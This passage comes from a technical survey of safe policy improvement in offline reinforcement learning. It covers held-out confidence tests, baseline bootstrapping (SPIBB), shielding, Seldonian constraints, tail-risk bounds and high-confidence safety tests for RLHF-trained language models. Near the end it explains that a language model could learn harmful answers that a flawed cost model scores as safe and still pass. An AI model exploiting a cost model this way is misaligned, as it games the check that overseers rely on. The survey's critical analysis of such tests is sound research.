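This stricter comparison can still approve a policy worse than the current one, because the current policy's performance is also an estimate. Suppose the current policy's true performance is 0.55 but the estimate from the test data is 0.50. A candidate with a true performance of 0.52 and a valid lower bound of 0.51 would then pass.

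*CSPI-MT* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2024) criticises the 2015 algorithm for ignoring this uncertainty. It instead computes a lower bound on the difference between the two policies and requires that bound to be above zero. The paper studies threshold policies, which treat everyone whose score is at or above a cutoff. If the current cutoff is 50 and the candidate's is 60, the policies differ only for people with scores of at least 50 but below 60. Everyone else contributes exactly zero to the difference and adds no noise.

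### The three case studies

Thomas and colleagues tested Daedalus2 on a grid world, mountain car and the advertising problem, with δ set to 0.05 in all three. In the grid world, the agent has to get from one corner of a 4 × 4 grid to the opposite corner, and it loses one point for each step.

On mountain car, the single-update algorithm needed 900 trajectories with the exact bound, and cross-validation cut that to 400. With the bootstrap bound, 50 were enough. These figures are rough, since the main comparison used only four dataset sizes: 50, 200, 900 and 5,000. With 5,000 trajectories, all three bounds led to an optimal policy.

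In the thesis, the ranking was similar on the grid world. With 50 trajectories, only the version combining the bootstrap and cross-validation changed the policy, but with 700, every version improved it.

The rate of false passes was below 0.6% in all three problems, which is encouraging, especially because Daedalus2 was reusing its test data. But the experiments were not a hard test of safety. The handmade grid-world policy was designed to leave room for improvement, so a candidate counted as a false pass only if it was worse than a mediocre policy. The advertising results also come from only ten trials.

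Cho and colleagues later tested their method on a harder simulation, in which the treatment was slightly harmful on average at every score and the baseline was to treat nobody. Any change of policy was therefore a false pass. Their method kept the rate of such changes to the chosen level even with moderate amounts of data.

### Testing several candidates

Using only a fifth of the data to choose a single candidate is risky. Thomas found that the chosen policy often failed the safety test after the search predicted it would pass, and suggested testing k candidates instead, each at a risk level of δ/k. This keeps the total chance of error within δ but makes each test stricter. With five candidates and δ = 0.05, each test has a risk level of 0.01, and a bound based on the normal distribution subtracts 2.33 standard errors instead of 1.64.

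Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, use this correction for problems with one treatment decision per person. Their learner can abstain in uncertain cases, leaving those decisions to the baseline policy. This resembles mixing with the initial policy, except that the learned policy makes all the other decisions. They train five candidates that abstain to different degrees, then test them in order, starting with the one that abstains least, until one passes.

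In simulations with at least 1,000 records, this method improved the policy more often and by a larger amount than two versions of the 2015 algorithm did, with false passes at or below 5%. With 500 records or fewer, testing a single candidate that never abstained worked better.

Dividing δ by k is more cautious than necessary when the candidates are similar. Cutoffs of 60 and 61 lead to the same decision for nearly everybody, so a data set that is misleading about one is usually misleading about the other. Cho and colleagues measure these correlations and compute simultaneous lower bounds, which are all correct at once with probability about 1 − δ. For similar candidates, the margins grow much less than they would with δ/k.

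At δ = 0.05, their method passed more than twice as often as the t-test version of the 2015 algorithm on two synthetic data sets, and about 50% more often on data about French job seekers. The exact version of the 2015 algorithm never passed, although at least half of the possible cutoffs were improvements. Testing several candidates explains only part of the gain, because their method also more than doubled the pass rate on the synthetic data with a single candidate. Both the single-candidate and multi-candidate versions of their method use a predictive model of the outcomes to reduce noise, and in the synthetic experiments that model had the correct form.

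Simultaneous bounds can replace the separate test set if the list of candidates is short and fixed. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) uses them for language models that generate N answers and return the one with the highest score. The method computes a lower bound on each candidate N's improvement over the default, N = 1, and chooses a larger N only if its bound is above zero. It can choose and test N on the same data because the bounds cover all the options at once. The guarantee is asymptotic, so it holds only approximately for a finite data set.

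### What δ limits

A safety test at δ = 0.05 ensures that the algorithm returns a bad policy at most 5% of the time. It does not give 95% confidence that a policy that has passed is good. Thomas shows this with an extreme example, an algorithm that ignores the data, returns some policy 5% of the time, and otherwise returns "no solution found". This algorithm meets the definition of safe because it can't return a bad policy more than 5% of the time. If the baseline is set higher than any policy can reach, the algorithm is still safe, but every policy it returns is bad.

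With probability at least 1 − δ, a safe algorithm returns either a good policy or "no solution found". In the thesis, Thomas renamed the method "safe policy improvement" because the original name wrongly implied that the method would improve the policy with high confidence.

The same problem arises in a less extreme example. Suppose developers test 1,000 candidates, each on its own fresh data. Of these, 90% are unsafe, meaning they perform below the baseline, and each unsafe candidate has a 5% chance of passing. The safe candidates pass half the time.

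| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Pass | 45 | 50 | 95 |
| Fail | 855 | 50 | 905 |

Every test kept its promise, since only 5% of the unsafe candidates passed. But 45 of the 95 policies that passed are unsafe, or about 47%. In general, if a share u of the candidates is unsafe, unsafe candidates pass with probability a, and safe ones pass with probability p, the share of passes that are false is

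ua / (ua + (1 − u)p).

The risk level limits only a. The other two numbers depend on how good the search is and how much data the test has.

Scientists face the same problem with significance tests. *Why Is It so Hard to Do Good Science?* works through a case in which 10% of the hypotheses are true and the test has a 5% error rate. The share of positive results that are false is 36% if the test detects 80% of the true hypotheses, and 60% if it detects only 30%. Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, warns that researchers who treat p = 0.05 as a discovery will be wrong at least 30% of the time.

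In the example with 1,000 candidates, more test data would help only up to a point. Even if every safe candidate passed, 45 of the 145 passes, or 31%, would be false. A better search would help more, because if only half the candidates were unsafe and everything else stayed the same, 9% of passes would be false. A stricter or more conservative test would also help. If unsafe candidates passed 0.5% of the time and safe ones still passed half the time, about 8% of passes would be false.

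A developer usually doesn't know what share of candidates is unsafe, so the 47% is an illustration, not an estimate for any real system. The share was probably much lower in the 2015 case studies, where the initial policies were easy to improve. It could be high where the existing policy is already good, such as in a hospital with experienced doctors, because few changes would improve it.

*Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) comes closer to controlling this share directly. It tests several candidates per round and applies false discovery rate control, a statistical method that limits the expected share of false passes among all passes. A round with no passes counts as a share of zero. So if every candidate in a round is unsafe, any pass is false, but the method can still pass one with probability δ.

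## Building the guarantee into training instead of a test (2016 onwards)

A held-out test leaves fewer records for training, and with a small log it often returns "no solution found". Supporters of a rival approach, which drops the test, argue that a developer can tell before training which parts of the log contain too little data to trust. A training method that keeps the old behaviour in those parts can learn from every record, and the guarantee then covers whatever policy it produces.

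Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, point out that the data needed for importance sampling can grow exponentially with the length of a trajectory, because it multiplies the weights from every step. A method that learns how the environment responds to each single action doesn't need to multiply weights this way.

In 2016, Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow built the guarantee into training. They considered every model of the environment compatible with the records and looked for the policy that does best under the worst of them. When Laroche and colleagues tried this method on a small grid, the agent stayed in the middle, where records were plentiful, instead of going to the goal. The method also included a safety test, which failed on every log with fewer than 50,000 trajectories.

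### Baseline bootstrapping

Laroche and colleagues proposed a simpler rule. Their method, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), has four steps:

1. Count how often each action occurs in each situation in the log.
2. Use the counts to estimate the chances of each next situation and the average reward.
3. Where an action occurs fewer than N∧ times in a situation, copy its probability from the behaviour policy.
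4. Choose all other probabilities to maximise the return in the estimated model.

"Bootstrapping" here means falling back on the behaviour policy and is unrelated to the statistical bootstrap. An example from the paper applies the rule to one situation with four actions.

| Action | Estimated value | Behaviour policy | Enough records? | SPIBB | Relaxed SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 | no | 0.1 | 0 |
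| B | 2 | 0.4 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 0.3 | yes | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| D | 4 | 0.2 | no | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Action D looks best, but its estimate comes from too few records, so the method keeps its probability at 0.2. The method can only move probability between B and C, and it moves all of B's to C. The relaxed version can also lower the probability of a rare action, but never raise it. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022) notes that the relaxed version has no theoretical guarantee, although it did better in the original experiments.

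### What the guarantee says

Call the new policy's performance minus the behaviour policy's the gain. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true gain ≥ estimated gain − 4V/(1 − γ) × √((2/N∧) × ln(2SA × 2^S / δ)),

where S is the number of situations, A the number of actions, and V the largest possible size of a return. The estimated gain is the gain in the model from step 2.

The square root in the formula is an upper bound, ε, on the error in the estimated probabilities for every action with at least N∧ records. An error of ε at each step can shift a policy's estimated performance by at most 2εV/(1 − γ), and the formula doubles this because it compares two policies. Rare actions add no error of their own because the proof treats each stretch of copied behaviour as part of the action before it, and the log directly records where such stretches lead. This works only if the behaviour policy produced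 the log.

Halving the margin requires four times as many records of each action the method may change. A larger N∧ therefore gives a stronger guarantee but lets the method change fewer actions.

The margin can be too large for the guarantee to be useful. Laroche and colleagues' main test problem has 25 situations and 4 actions, with returns between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.95. For N∧ = 20 and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 128, which is far larger than the whole range of returns, so the guarantee rules nothing out. Reducing the margin to 0.1 would take about 33 million records of each action to be changed in each situation.

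Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023) tightened the formula in *More for Less* by rewriting each step with many possible outcomes as a chain of steps with two outcomes each. The required number of records then grows with the logarithm of the number of situations instead of in proportion to it. For a problem with 100 situations and 4 actions, and an allowed loss of 0.1 at 90% confidence, the original formula requires about 100 million records per situation and action. The new one still requires more than 10 million, which they call infeasible in practice.

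Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, pooled records from situations known to follow the same probabilities, such as equally slippery squares on a frozen lake. On some problems this cut the data needed for a good policy by a factor of more than 100. Pooling also made some of the worst runs worse, because one wrong estimate now affected many situations. They note that every drop in performance stayed within the allowed loss, but that loss was about 2,895 points in Taxi, an exercise where a standard delivery earns 20.

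Researchers therefore usually set N∧ by hand. The case for the method then depends on how it performs in experiments.

### The gridworld results

In Laroche and colleagues' test problem, an agent crosses a 5 × 5 grid from one corner to the opposite corner and earns a reward of 1 on arrival, which counts for less the later it arrives. Each move goes in the chosen direction only 75% of the time. The behaviour policy's performance is 0.4 and the best possible is 0.6. The researchers generated logs of 10 to 10,000 trajectories, trained a policy on each, and repeated this 100,000 times. They reported mean performance over all runs and over the worst 1%.

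Ordinary learning from the estimated model beat the behaviour policy on average, but its worst runs were sometimes catastrophic, even with very large logs. The behaviour policy takes some actions so rarely that even a big log may contain only one or two examples of each. If those examples happened to turn out well, the learned policy relied on those actions.

With SPIBB, the worst 1% of runs performed at least as well as the behaviour policy, except for a slight shortfall with logs of 10 trajectories and a low N∧. At N∧ = 20, SPIBB was safe and came close to the optimum on large logs. On randomly generated problems with a very good behaviour policy, it was the only safe method tested. When the behaviour policy was poor, ordinary learning was also safe and improved faster on small logs.

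These are strong results for a method whose formal guarantee was empty at the same settings. But Laroche and colleagues could test each N∧ in the true environment, which a developer with only a log can't do. Such tuning can matter a lot, as it did for a competing method in the same study that subtracts a penalty from the reward of actions with few records. For an action with N records, the penalty derived from theory was 100/√N, but 0.003/√N worked best. With 0.004 in place of 0.003, the agent was too cautious to approach the goal, and with 0.002 the penalty made almost no difference.

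The study also included a version of the 2015 held-out method, which was nearly safe but stayed well short of the optimum. This comparison is less informative than it looks because the researchers chose δ = 0.9 as the best compromise, which means only 10% confidence. At that setting, the t-test formula puts the "lower bound" above the estimate. Their version also compared eleven mixtures of the new and old policies on the test data and returned the one with the highest bound, instead of testing a single candidate. The comparison still supports the complaint about refusals, since a real test at δ = 0.05 would have changed the policy less often.

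### Pessimism with neural networks

Laroche and colleagues describe their algorithms as pessimistic, because the algorithms don't assume that an untried action will turn out well. Much of offline reinforcement learning now works this way. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes two common approaches: keeping the policy close to actions in the data, and lowering the estimated value of actions that the data don't support.

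Both address the same problem. A learner usually estimates an action's value as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what the learner would do next. If a neural network overestimates the value of an action missing from the log, the learner plans to take that action, and the error spreads to the estimated values of all the situations that lead to that choice.

Pessimism reduces this error but seldom gives a developer a usable bound. The SPIBB formula needs repeated visits to the same situation, but a patient or robot described by many continuous measurements is almost never in exactly the same situation twice. The formula's margin also grows with the number of situations.

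For a neural-network version of SPIBB, Laroche and colleagues replaced counts with pseudo-counts. A record of the same action in a situation at distance 0.3 counts as 0.7 of a visit, and one at distance 1 or more doesn't count. On a simulated helicopter task with logs of 10,000 to 30,000 steps, an ordinary network-based learner did much worse than the behaviour policy. The SPIBB version improved the mean with N∧ of 1 or more, and the average of the worst 10% of runs with N∧ of 8 or more. No theorem links these pseudo-counts to the network's error, so the evidence is only experimental.

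Wienhöft and colleagues observe that methods for large problems are often designed without considering whether they reliably improve on an existing policy. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) extends the theory to neural networks by keeping each update close to the current policy. But its agent learns while acting, so it can collect new data after every update, unlike an agent trained on a fixed log.

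### Shielding the fallback policy

Copying the behaviour policy is only as safe as that policy. If doctors occasionally give a dangerous drug combination, SPIBB copies that habit because it is rare. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen make this criticism in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and add a shield, a list of permitted actions for each situation.

To build the shield, the method computes an interval for the probability of each possible next situation. It then assumes the worst probabilities within these intervals and calculates the chance of reaching an unsafe situation before the goal. The shield blocks an action if this chance is too high even when the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The method also removes blocked actions from the behaviour policy and spreads their probability equally over the permitted ones. SPIBB then runs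 as before, with the shielded behaviour policy as its fallback.

With a limit of 0.2 and a confidence level of 90%, each permitted action leaves the agent a way to continue with a true risk of at most 20%. This doesn't limit the risk of the whole run to 20%, because the shield doesn't count risks already taken. Suppose an action has a 10% chance of disaster and otherwise leaves the agent somewhere it could stay safe. The shield permits it every time, and an agent that takes it ten times has a 65% chance of disaster.

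The guarantee also requires that the developer know which situations are unsafe and which transitions are possible, and that every situation have at least one action within the limit. The guaranteed improvement is now measured against the shielded behaviour policy, which may earn less reward than the original.

Galesloot and colleagues ran four test problems 1,000 times each. The shield helped most when logs were small, and with large logs the shielded and unshielded versions performed about equally. In the largest problem, a simplified Pacman game with 118,000 situations, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run. The experiments used N∧ values of 3 and 7, so the evidence for improved returns is again mainly experimental.

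### Training on the lower bound itself

*Hi-CoLA* (Kang, Koutsopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses the 2015 lower bound during training. It trains a policy that decides when a bus should leave its fixed route to pick up passengers who have requested a ride.

The method first makes many slightly altered copies of the behaviour policy and discards those that differ too much from it. It then uses the same log to compute the capped lower bound for each remaining copy, with δ = 0.1. A neural network learns to predict the bound from a policy's parameters. Training then adjusts the policy to raise the predicted bound, and stops when the policy differs too much from the behaviour policy. The new policy is deployed and produces the log for the next round.

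The network makes this search practical, because computing the bound directly is slow. Capping also removes information that could guide the search, because small changes to the policy no longer affect a weighted return once it is above the cap.

On a simulated route with nine stops, the average ridership in the worst 5% of cases rose by 11.3%. Three standard offline methods gained between 5.1% and 8.6%, and Daedalus, the repeated algorithm from 2015, gained 0.8%. In a second simulation, based on a bus route through a medical district in Chicago, performance also rose steadily during training.

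Kang and colleagues say the method yields a "deploy-or-not certificate" against a baseline. The 2015 theorem doesn't support this claim, because the search looks for a policy with a high bound on the same data used to compute the bound, so the winner's curse applies. The search also raises the network's prediction of the bound, which could be too high. They describe no check of the final policy on fresh trajectories before deployment. Setting some trajectories aside and computing the bound on them once would fix this, but it would also bring back the held-out test.

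### Certifying the training set

In *Certified Safety Curation* (2026), Haroon and Fleming apply the guarantee to the data instead of the policy. Their method is for problems where nobody can write down a reliable measure of harm, but people can say which of two short clips looks safer. A network learns a safety score from these comparisons. The method keeps the trajectories with the highest average scores and trains a policy to imitate them.

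To choose the cutoff, the developer draws 200 trajectories at random and labels each by whether its total cost exceeded a budget. At most a fraction α = 0.25 of the selected trajectories should be unsafe, with δ = 0.1. The method starts with the top 15% of scores and tests gradually looser cutoffs. It stops at the first failure and uses the last cutoff that passed.

For example, if 30 of the labelled trajectories are in the top 15%, that cutoff passes only if at most 4 of them are unsafe. If a quarter of the selection were unsafe, a sample of 30 would contain 4 or fewer unsafe trajectories just under 10% of the time. The method can test many cutoffs without dividing δ among them, because it makes an error only if the first bad cutoff in the sequence passes.

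Haroon and Fleming tried this on 15 simulated robot tasks, using the simulators' own cost measures in place of human judgments. The method certified a training set on four tasks. On the other 11, it fell back on a cautious selection marked as uncertified. The trained policies stayed within budget on 12 tasks, including all four with a certificate.

The gap between four and twelve comes partly from the strict labels, which count a trajectory with a cost of 26 against a budget of 25 as fully unsafe. A policy can also be unsafe when most or all of its training trajectories are safe. On the Swimmer task, only 14.5% of the selected trajectories were unsafe, yet the policy's average cost was 59 against a budget of 20. A policy that imitated only trajectories known to be safe also went over budget on that task. Small copying errors can take a policy into situations that none of its examples cover.

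Haroon and Fleming acknowledge this limit, and also computed a separate bound on each trained policy's expected cost by running it in the simulator. That bound confirmed that the policy was within budget on ten of the 15 tasks in every repetition. They argue that certifying the data first is still worthwhile, because it needs no contact with the environment and other learning methods can reuse the certified data. One such method went well over budget on two navigation tasks when trained on all the data, but stayed within budget in all 36 runs on selections from the four certified tasks.

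### The case for keeping the test

Defenders of the held-out test reply that it works with any training method. Sawarni and colleagues, for example, treat their learner as a black box that proposes a policy, so their safety guarantee doesn't depend on how the learner works.

A guarantee built into training holds only if the training method's assumptions do. Pseudo-counts may treat two situations as similar when the same action has different effects in them, N∧ may be too low, or a network may overestimate a lower bound. A held-out test can catch all of these errors because it scores the finished policy on recorded outcomes, without using the learner's model. The test also assumes, among other things, that behaviour probabilities are known and trajectories are independent, but these assumptions don't depend on how training went.

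A developer can also train with SPIBB and then test the result. SPIBB makes a candidate easier to test with importance sampling, because every copied action has a ratio of exactly 1 and leaves the importance weight unchanged. In the example with four actions, choosing A or D multiplies the weight by 1, and choosing C multiplies it by 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3. The test still needs its own records, which leaves fewer for training, so more actions fall below N∧ and keep their original probabilities.

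## Testing for harm and rare bad outcomes, not only average return (2019 onwards)

The tests described so far all bound the average return, which can hide harm in two ways. The designers may have given the harm too little weight in the reward, as in the vasopressin study, where small gains could outweigh a death. Or the harm may be so rare that it barely changes the average.

### The Seldonian framework

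In 2019, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, separated harm from the return. The user supplies a risk level δ and a measure of undesirable behaviour, g, which is 0 or less when a policy is acceptable. The algorithm must satisfy

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

where D is the data, a is the algorithm, and a(D) is the policy it returns when given D. Within this limit it tries to maximise the return as usual. Thomas and colleagues call such an algorithm Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*.

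The held-out algorithm of 2015 is a special case in which g is the baseline minus the policy's performance. "No solution found" always counts as acceptable. Users can set several constraints, each with its own g and δ.

If a user wants at most 5% of days to include a dangerous event, that 5% belongs in g, not in δ. The risk level δ limits how often, over many possible data sets, the algorithm would return a policy that breaks the 5% rule. Other methods limit the expected rate of harm, averaged over data sets. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that these bounds are tighter on average but permit occasional violations, and that neither type of guarantee is strictly better.

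The user doesn't have to know which policies are harmful, only how to recognise harm in a record. For example, the user could score a trajectory −1 if something bad happened and 0 otherwise. Then

g = average score under the existing policy − average score under the candidate.

If harm occurs in 4% of trajectories under the existing policy and 3% under the candidate, g is −0.04 − (−0.03) = −0.01, so the candidate is acceptable. The evaluator estimates the candidate's average score with importance weights, as for the return.

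### Why not just penalise harm in the reward?

A designer could instead subtract points from the reward whenever harm occurs. Thomas and colleagues object that it is hard to know how large the penalty should be. A learner with limited data may also return a policy that does worse even on the penalised reward.

They show the first problem with an example from ordinary prediction, using entrance exams to predict the average university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students on a scale from 0 to 4. Standard linear regression overestimated men's grades relative to women's by 0.28 points. Adding a penalty for this gap reduced it to 0.26 with a weight of 0.1 and to 0.04 with a weight of 1, but a user would not know in advance which weight was enough. Their Seldonian version, set to keep the gap below 0.05 with about 95% confidence, produced a gap of 0.03 but was slightly less accurate overall.

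### The insulin study

People with type 1 diabetes inject insulin before meals to keep their blood sugar from rising too high. Too much insulin makes it fall too low, which can cause confusion, coma or death. A simple formula sets the dose:

dose = carbohydrate in the meal / CR + (blood sugar − target) / CF,

where a doctor tunes the settings CR and CF for each patient. Suppose a meal contains 60 grams of carbohydrate and the patient's blood sugar is 50 mg/dL above the target. With CR = 10 and CF = 12.5, the dose is 6 + 4 = 10 units. With CR = 8.5 and CF = 10, it is about 12 units. For the simulated patient in the study, the first pair of settings was close to the best possible and the second caused frequent low blood sugar.

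Thomas and colleagues used a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials of diabetes treatments. Each trajectory was one day with three meals of random size at random times. The existing policy picked new settings at random every day, with CR between 8.5 and 11 and CF between 10 and 15. Each of the 27 candidates picked its settings from a rectangle covering a quarter of that range.

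The return penalised blood sugar readings away from the target, with low readings counting twice as much as equally distant high ones. The constraint g used the same penalty but ignored high readings, so a candidate was unsafe if it made low blood sugar worse than under the existing policy.

The importance weights were unusually simple because the policy chose its settings only once a day. Estimating a candidate's performance amounted to averaging the results from the days when the random settings fell inside its rectangle, about a quarter of the log. The researchers also used a rough model of the patient to reduce noise.

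The algorithm applied a t-test to every candidate, dividing δ = 0.05 by 28 to cover the 27 candidates and the existing policy. Because the list was short and fixed, it didn't need a separate test set. Among the candidates that passed, it chose the one with the highest estimated return. A comparison algorithm skipped the test and chose the candidate with the highest estimated return.

In 200 trials, the Seldonian algorithm sometimes changed the policy with one month of data, always did so with about five months, and never increased low blood sugar. The comparison algorithm often increased it when data were scarce, even though its reward penalised low readings. The comparison algorithm needed about 75 days of data before it was safe 95% of the time. The Seldonian algorithm began changing the policy frequently at about the same point, so the safety test caused little delay. In further experiments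 on all ten of the simulator's adult patients, the Seldonian algorithm's error rate stayed well below 5%.

This was an easy problem for off-policy evaluation, with two settings and one choice per day. Coverage was also good, because the existing policy varied the settings every day.

The amount of data needed can also be much larger. The Seldonian Toolkit's *Seldonian reinforcement learning for safe diabetes treatment*, a later tutorial from the same research group, repeats the exercise with a different simulator and patient. Its algorithm could place the smaller rectangle anywhere in the original range, and it held out half the data for the test. It made its first changes with about 15 days of data but needed about 1,000 days to make a change in every trial. The tutorial ran 100 trials at each data size, and none broke the constraint. However, it computed its safety threshold from 5,000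 simulated days under the existing policy, which no real patient could supply.

### Harms that nobody listed

In the 2019 study, the Seldonian algorithm reduced low blood sugar but often increased the time the patient spent with high blood sugar, which the constraint g did not prevent. When Thomas and colleagues changed the constraint to forbid an increase in high blood sugar, the algorithm returned "no solution found" in all 32 trials. This was correct because every candidate either broke the new constraint or lowered the return.

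They state that the framework does not solve the problem of "undesirable behavior that the user never considered". The high-blood-sugar result shows how this can happen even with a harm that doctors know well. A user can add a constraint for each harm they think of, but the candidate has to pass a test for each constraint, so the algorithm will usually need more data as constraints are added. In *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, an earlier version of the paper, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017) add that it is generally impossible to guarantee that undesirable behaviour will never occur, so a Seldonian algorithm only makes it unlikely.

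### Estimating the worst 5% of outcomes

In the insulin study, g was itself an average. A policy could improve that average by preventing many mild blood sugar lows while causing an occasional severe one. To detect this, an evaluator has to estimate the distribution of outcomes, including the worst ones.

In 2021, Chandak, Niekum and colleagues, in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, showed that importance weights can do this too. For any value v, the estimated chance that the candidate's return is v or less is

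(sum of the weights of logged trajectories with returns of v or less) / n,

where n is the number of trajectories in the log. In the earlier example with two choices between A and B, the four trajectories give these estimates:

| Return | Importance weight | Chance of this return | Chance of this return or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
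| 10 | 2.88 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

The worst 5% of outcomes are the 2% with a return of 0 and another 3% with a return of 4. Their average return, called the **conditional value at risk** (CVaR) at the 5% level, is (0.02 × 0 + 0.03 × 4) / 0.05 = 2.4, compared with 8.6 for all outcomes.

To bound it, Chandak and colleagues first pick several return values. For each one, they compute a confidence interval for the chance of a return that low or lower, using methods such as the 2015 capped bound. They divide δ among the intervals so that all of them hold at once. Because this chance never falls as the return value rises, the intervals also limit it at all the values in between. Together, these limits form a band that contains the whole true distribution. The lower bound on CVaR is the lowest CVaR of any distribution that fits inside the band.

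The same band gives bounds for the mean, the median and the variance, and all of these bounds hold simultaneously. In simulations, the bound on the mean was competitive with the 2015 bound, although the method was not designed specifically for means.

Bounds on the worst outcomes needed more data than bounds on the median. If the confidence band allows a 5% chance of the lowest possible return, the lower bound on the 5% CVaR equals that return and is uninformative. Even with unweighted data and no bad outcomes in the log, ruling out that chance with Hoeffding's inequality takes about 600 trajectories at δ = 0.05. Importance weights increase that number. Chandak and colleagues also offer bootstrap bounds, which were much tighter but only approximate.

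### The rule of three

Sometimes the user simply wants to know how often a particular harm would occur, and the tests so far contain no examples of it. Suppose the harm occurs with probability p in each independent trial. The chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper 95% bound of

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

This is the **rule of three**. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 3.

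| Trials with no harm | Upper 95% bound on the rate of harm |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 4,000 | 0.075% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001%, or one in a million |

The 200 trials in the insulin study are therefore enough to show that the algorithm's error rate on that simulated patient was below the 5% limit. But showing that a harm occurs less than once in a million runs requires about three million runs without that harm. If the harm occurs once in those three million runs, the upper bound on its rate rises to about 4.7 in three million, or 1.6 in a million.

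The rule applies to independent trials of the candidate itself. With logged data, the bound also depends on the importance weights. If no trajectory can have a weight above 10, the candidate causes the harm at most ten times as often as the behaviour policy does. A log of n trajectories without the harm then bounds the candidate's harm rate at 30/n, so showing that the rate is at most one in a million requires 30 million such trajectories.

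The approximate bounds are particularly misleading for rare harms. If harm counts as 1 and no harm as 0, a sample without harm has a mean and standard deviation of 0, so the t-test gives an upper bound of 0 whether the sample contains 30 trials or three million. Hoeffding's inequality remains valid, but certifying a harm rate of at most one in a million with it would take about 1.5 trillion harm-free trials.

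### A safety test for language models

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. The language model then learns to write answers with high scores.

In 2023, Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF, which trains one model to score how helpful an answer is and another to score how harmful it is. It then trains the language model to maximise the helpfulness score while keeping the average harmfulness score at or below a threshold. However, the method doesn't limit the probability that the finished model's average harmfulness score exceeds the threshold.

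Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added a held-out safety test. Their method, HC-RLHF, has four steps:

1. Train a reward model on judgments of which answer is more helpful, and a cost model on judgments of which is more harmful.
2. Divide a set of prompts into a training part and a test part.
3. Train the language model on the first part, maximising reward while keeping the average cost plus a safety margin below the threshold.
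4. Have the trained model answer the test prompts, and compute an upper confidence bound on its average cost with a t-test. Return the model if the bound is at or below the threshold, and otherwise return "no solution found".

The margin in step 3 makes training deliberately pessimistic. It is twice the margin that the test will use, plus four times the margin for a single training batch. The researchers chose these multiples by experiment. A model that meets this stricter limit in training has a better chance of passing the test.

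The test needs no importance weights, since the candidate answers the test prompts itself. This works because the task ends after one answer, so the candidate's choices cannot affect which prompts come next, as they would if it acted over many steps.

Without weights, the margin is small. With 4,000 test prompts and δ = 0.1, it is about 2% of the standard deviation of the costs. For a standard deviation of 5 and a threshold of 0, a model passes if its average cost on the test prompts is below about −0.1.

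Chittepu and colleagues applied the method to three small open models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters: Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B. They used a larger model, GPT-4o-mini, to compare the answers of the two 3-billion-parameter models with those from Safe RLHF on 100 new prompts.

| Model | Judged on | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.2-3B | helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
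| LLaMA3.2-3B | harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | helpfulness | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | harmlessness | 49% | 18% | 33% |

The results favour HC-RLHF throughout, but with only 100 prompts, the differences in harmlessness are close to what chance could produce.

To check the guarantee, they trained Qwen2-1.5B 30 times on resampled sets of 1,000 prompts, with δ = 0.1. Every candidate passed the test and was also safe on a large separate set of prompts. If the trials were independent, 30 without a failure would put the failure rate below 9.5% with 95% confidence, just enough to support the promised 10%. However, the resampled data sets were not fully independent. Because no candidate was unsafe, the experiment couldn't show whether the test would reject an unsafe one.

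In another experiment, they trained LLaMA3.2-3B with five thresholds from 0 down to −12. HC-RLHF met all five, and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12. They ran each setting only once. (The printed algorithm compares the test bound with 0 whatever the threshold is, which is correct only for a threshold of 0.)

### A cost score is not harm

The test bounds the average output of the cost model, which may differ from the harm the answers would do. Using new prompts protects against luck in the choice of prompts, but not against errors in the cost model, because training and testing use the same cost model. If it gives low scores to a type of harmful answer, the language model can learn to write such answers and still pass.

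The threshold is also hard to interpret. Chittepu and colleagues train the cost model only on comparisons, and the predicted probability that people judge answer A more harmful than answer B depends on the difference between their costs. Costs of 3 and 1 give a probability of about 88%, and so do costs of −1 and −3. The comparisons therefore don't determine which cost separates harmful answers from harmless ones. Subtracting 4 from every cost leaves all the predictions unchanged, but it could turn a failing model into a passing one.

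Safe RLHF uses extra training terms to push the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it. HC-RLHF omits these terms. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue that the terms are not enough, because the comparisons outnumber the labels. For example, five answers have five labels but ten possible comparisons. A harmless answer can get a positive cost just because it is slightly riskier than other harmless ones.

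They also found that the Safe RLHF cost model reacts to keywords. Someone writing a novel asked how a character could pick a lock, and the answer was to call a locksmith or wait. The cost model rated this answer unsafe.

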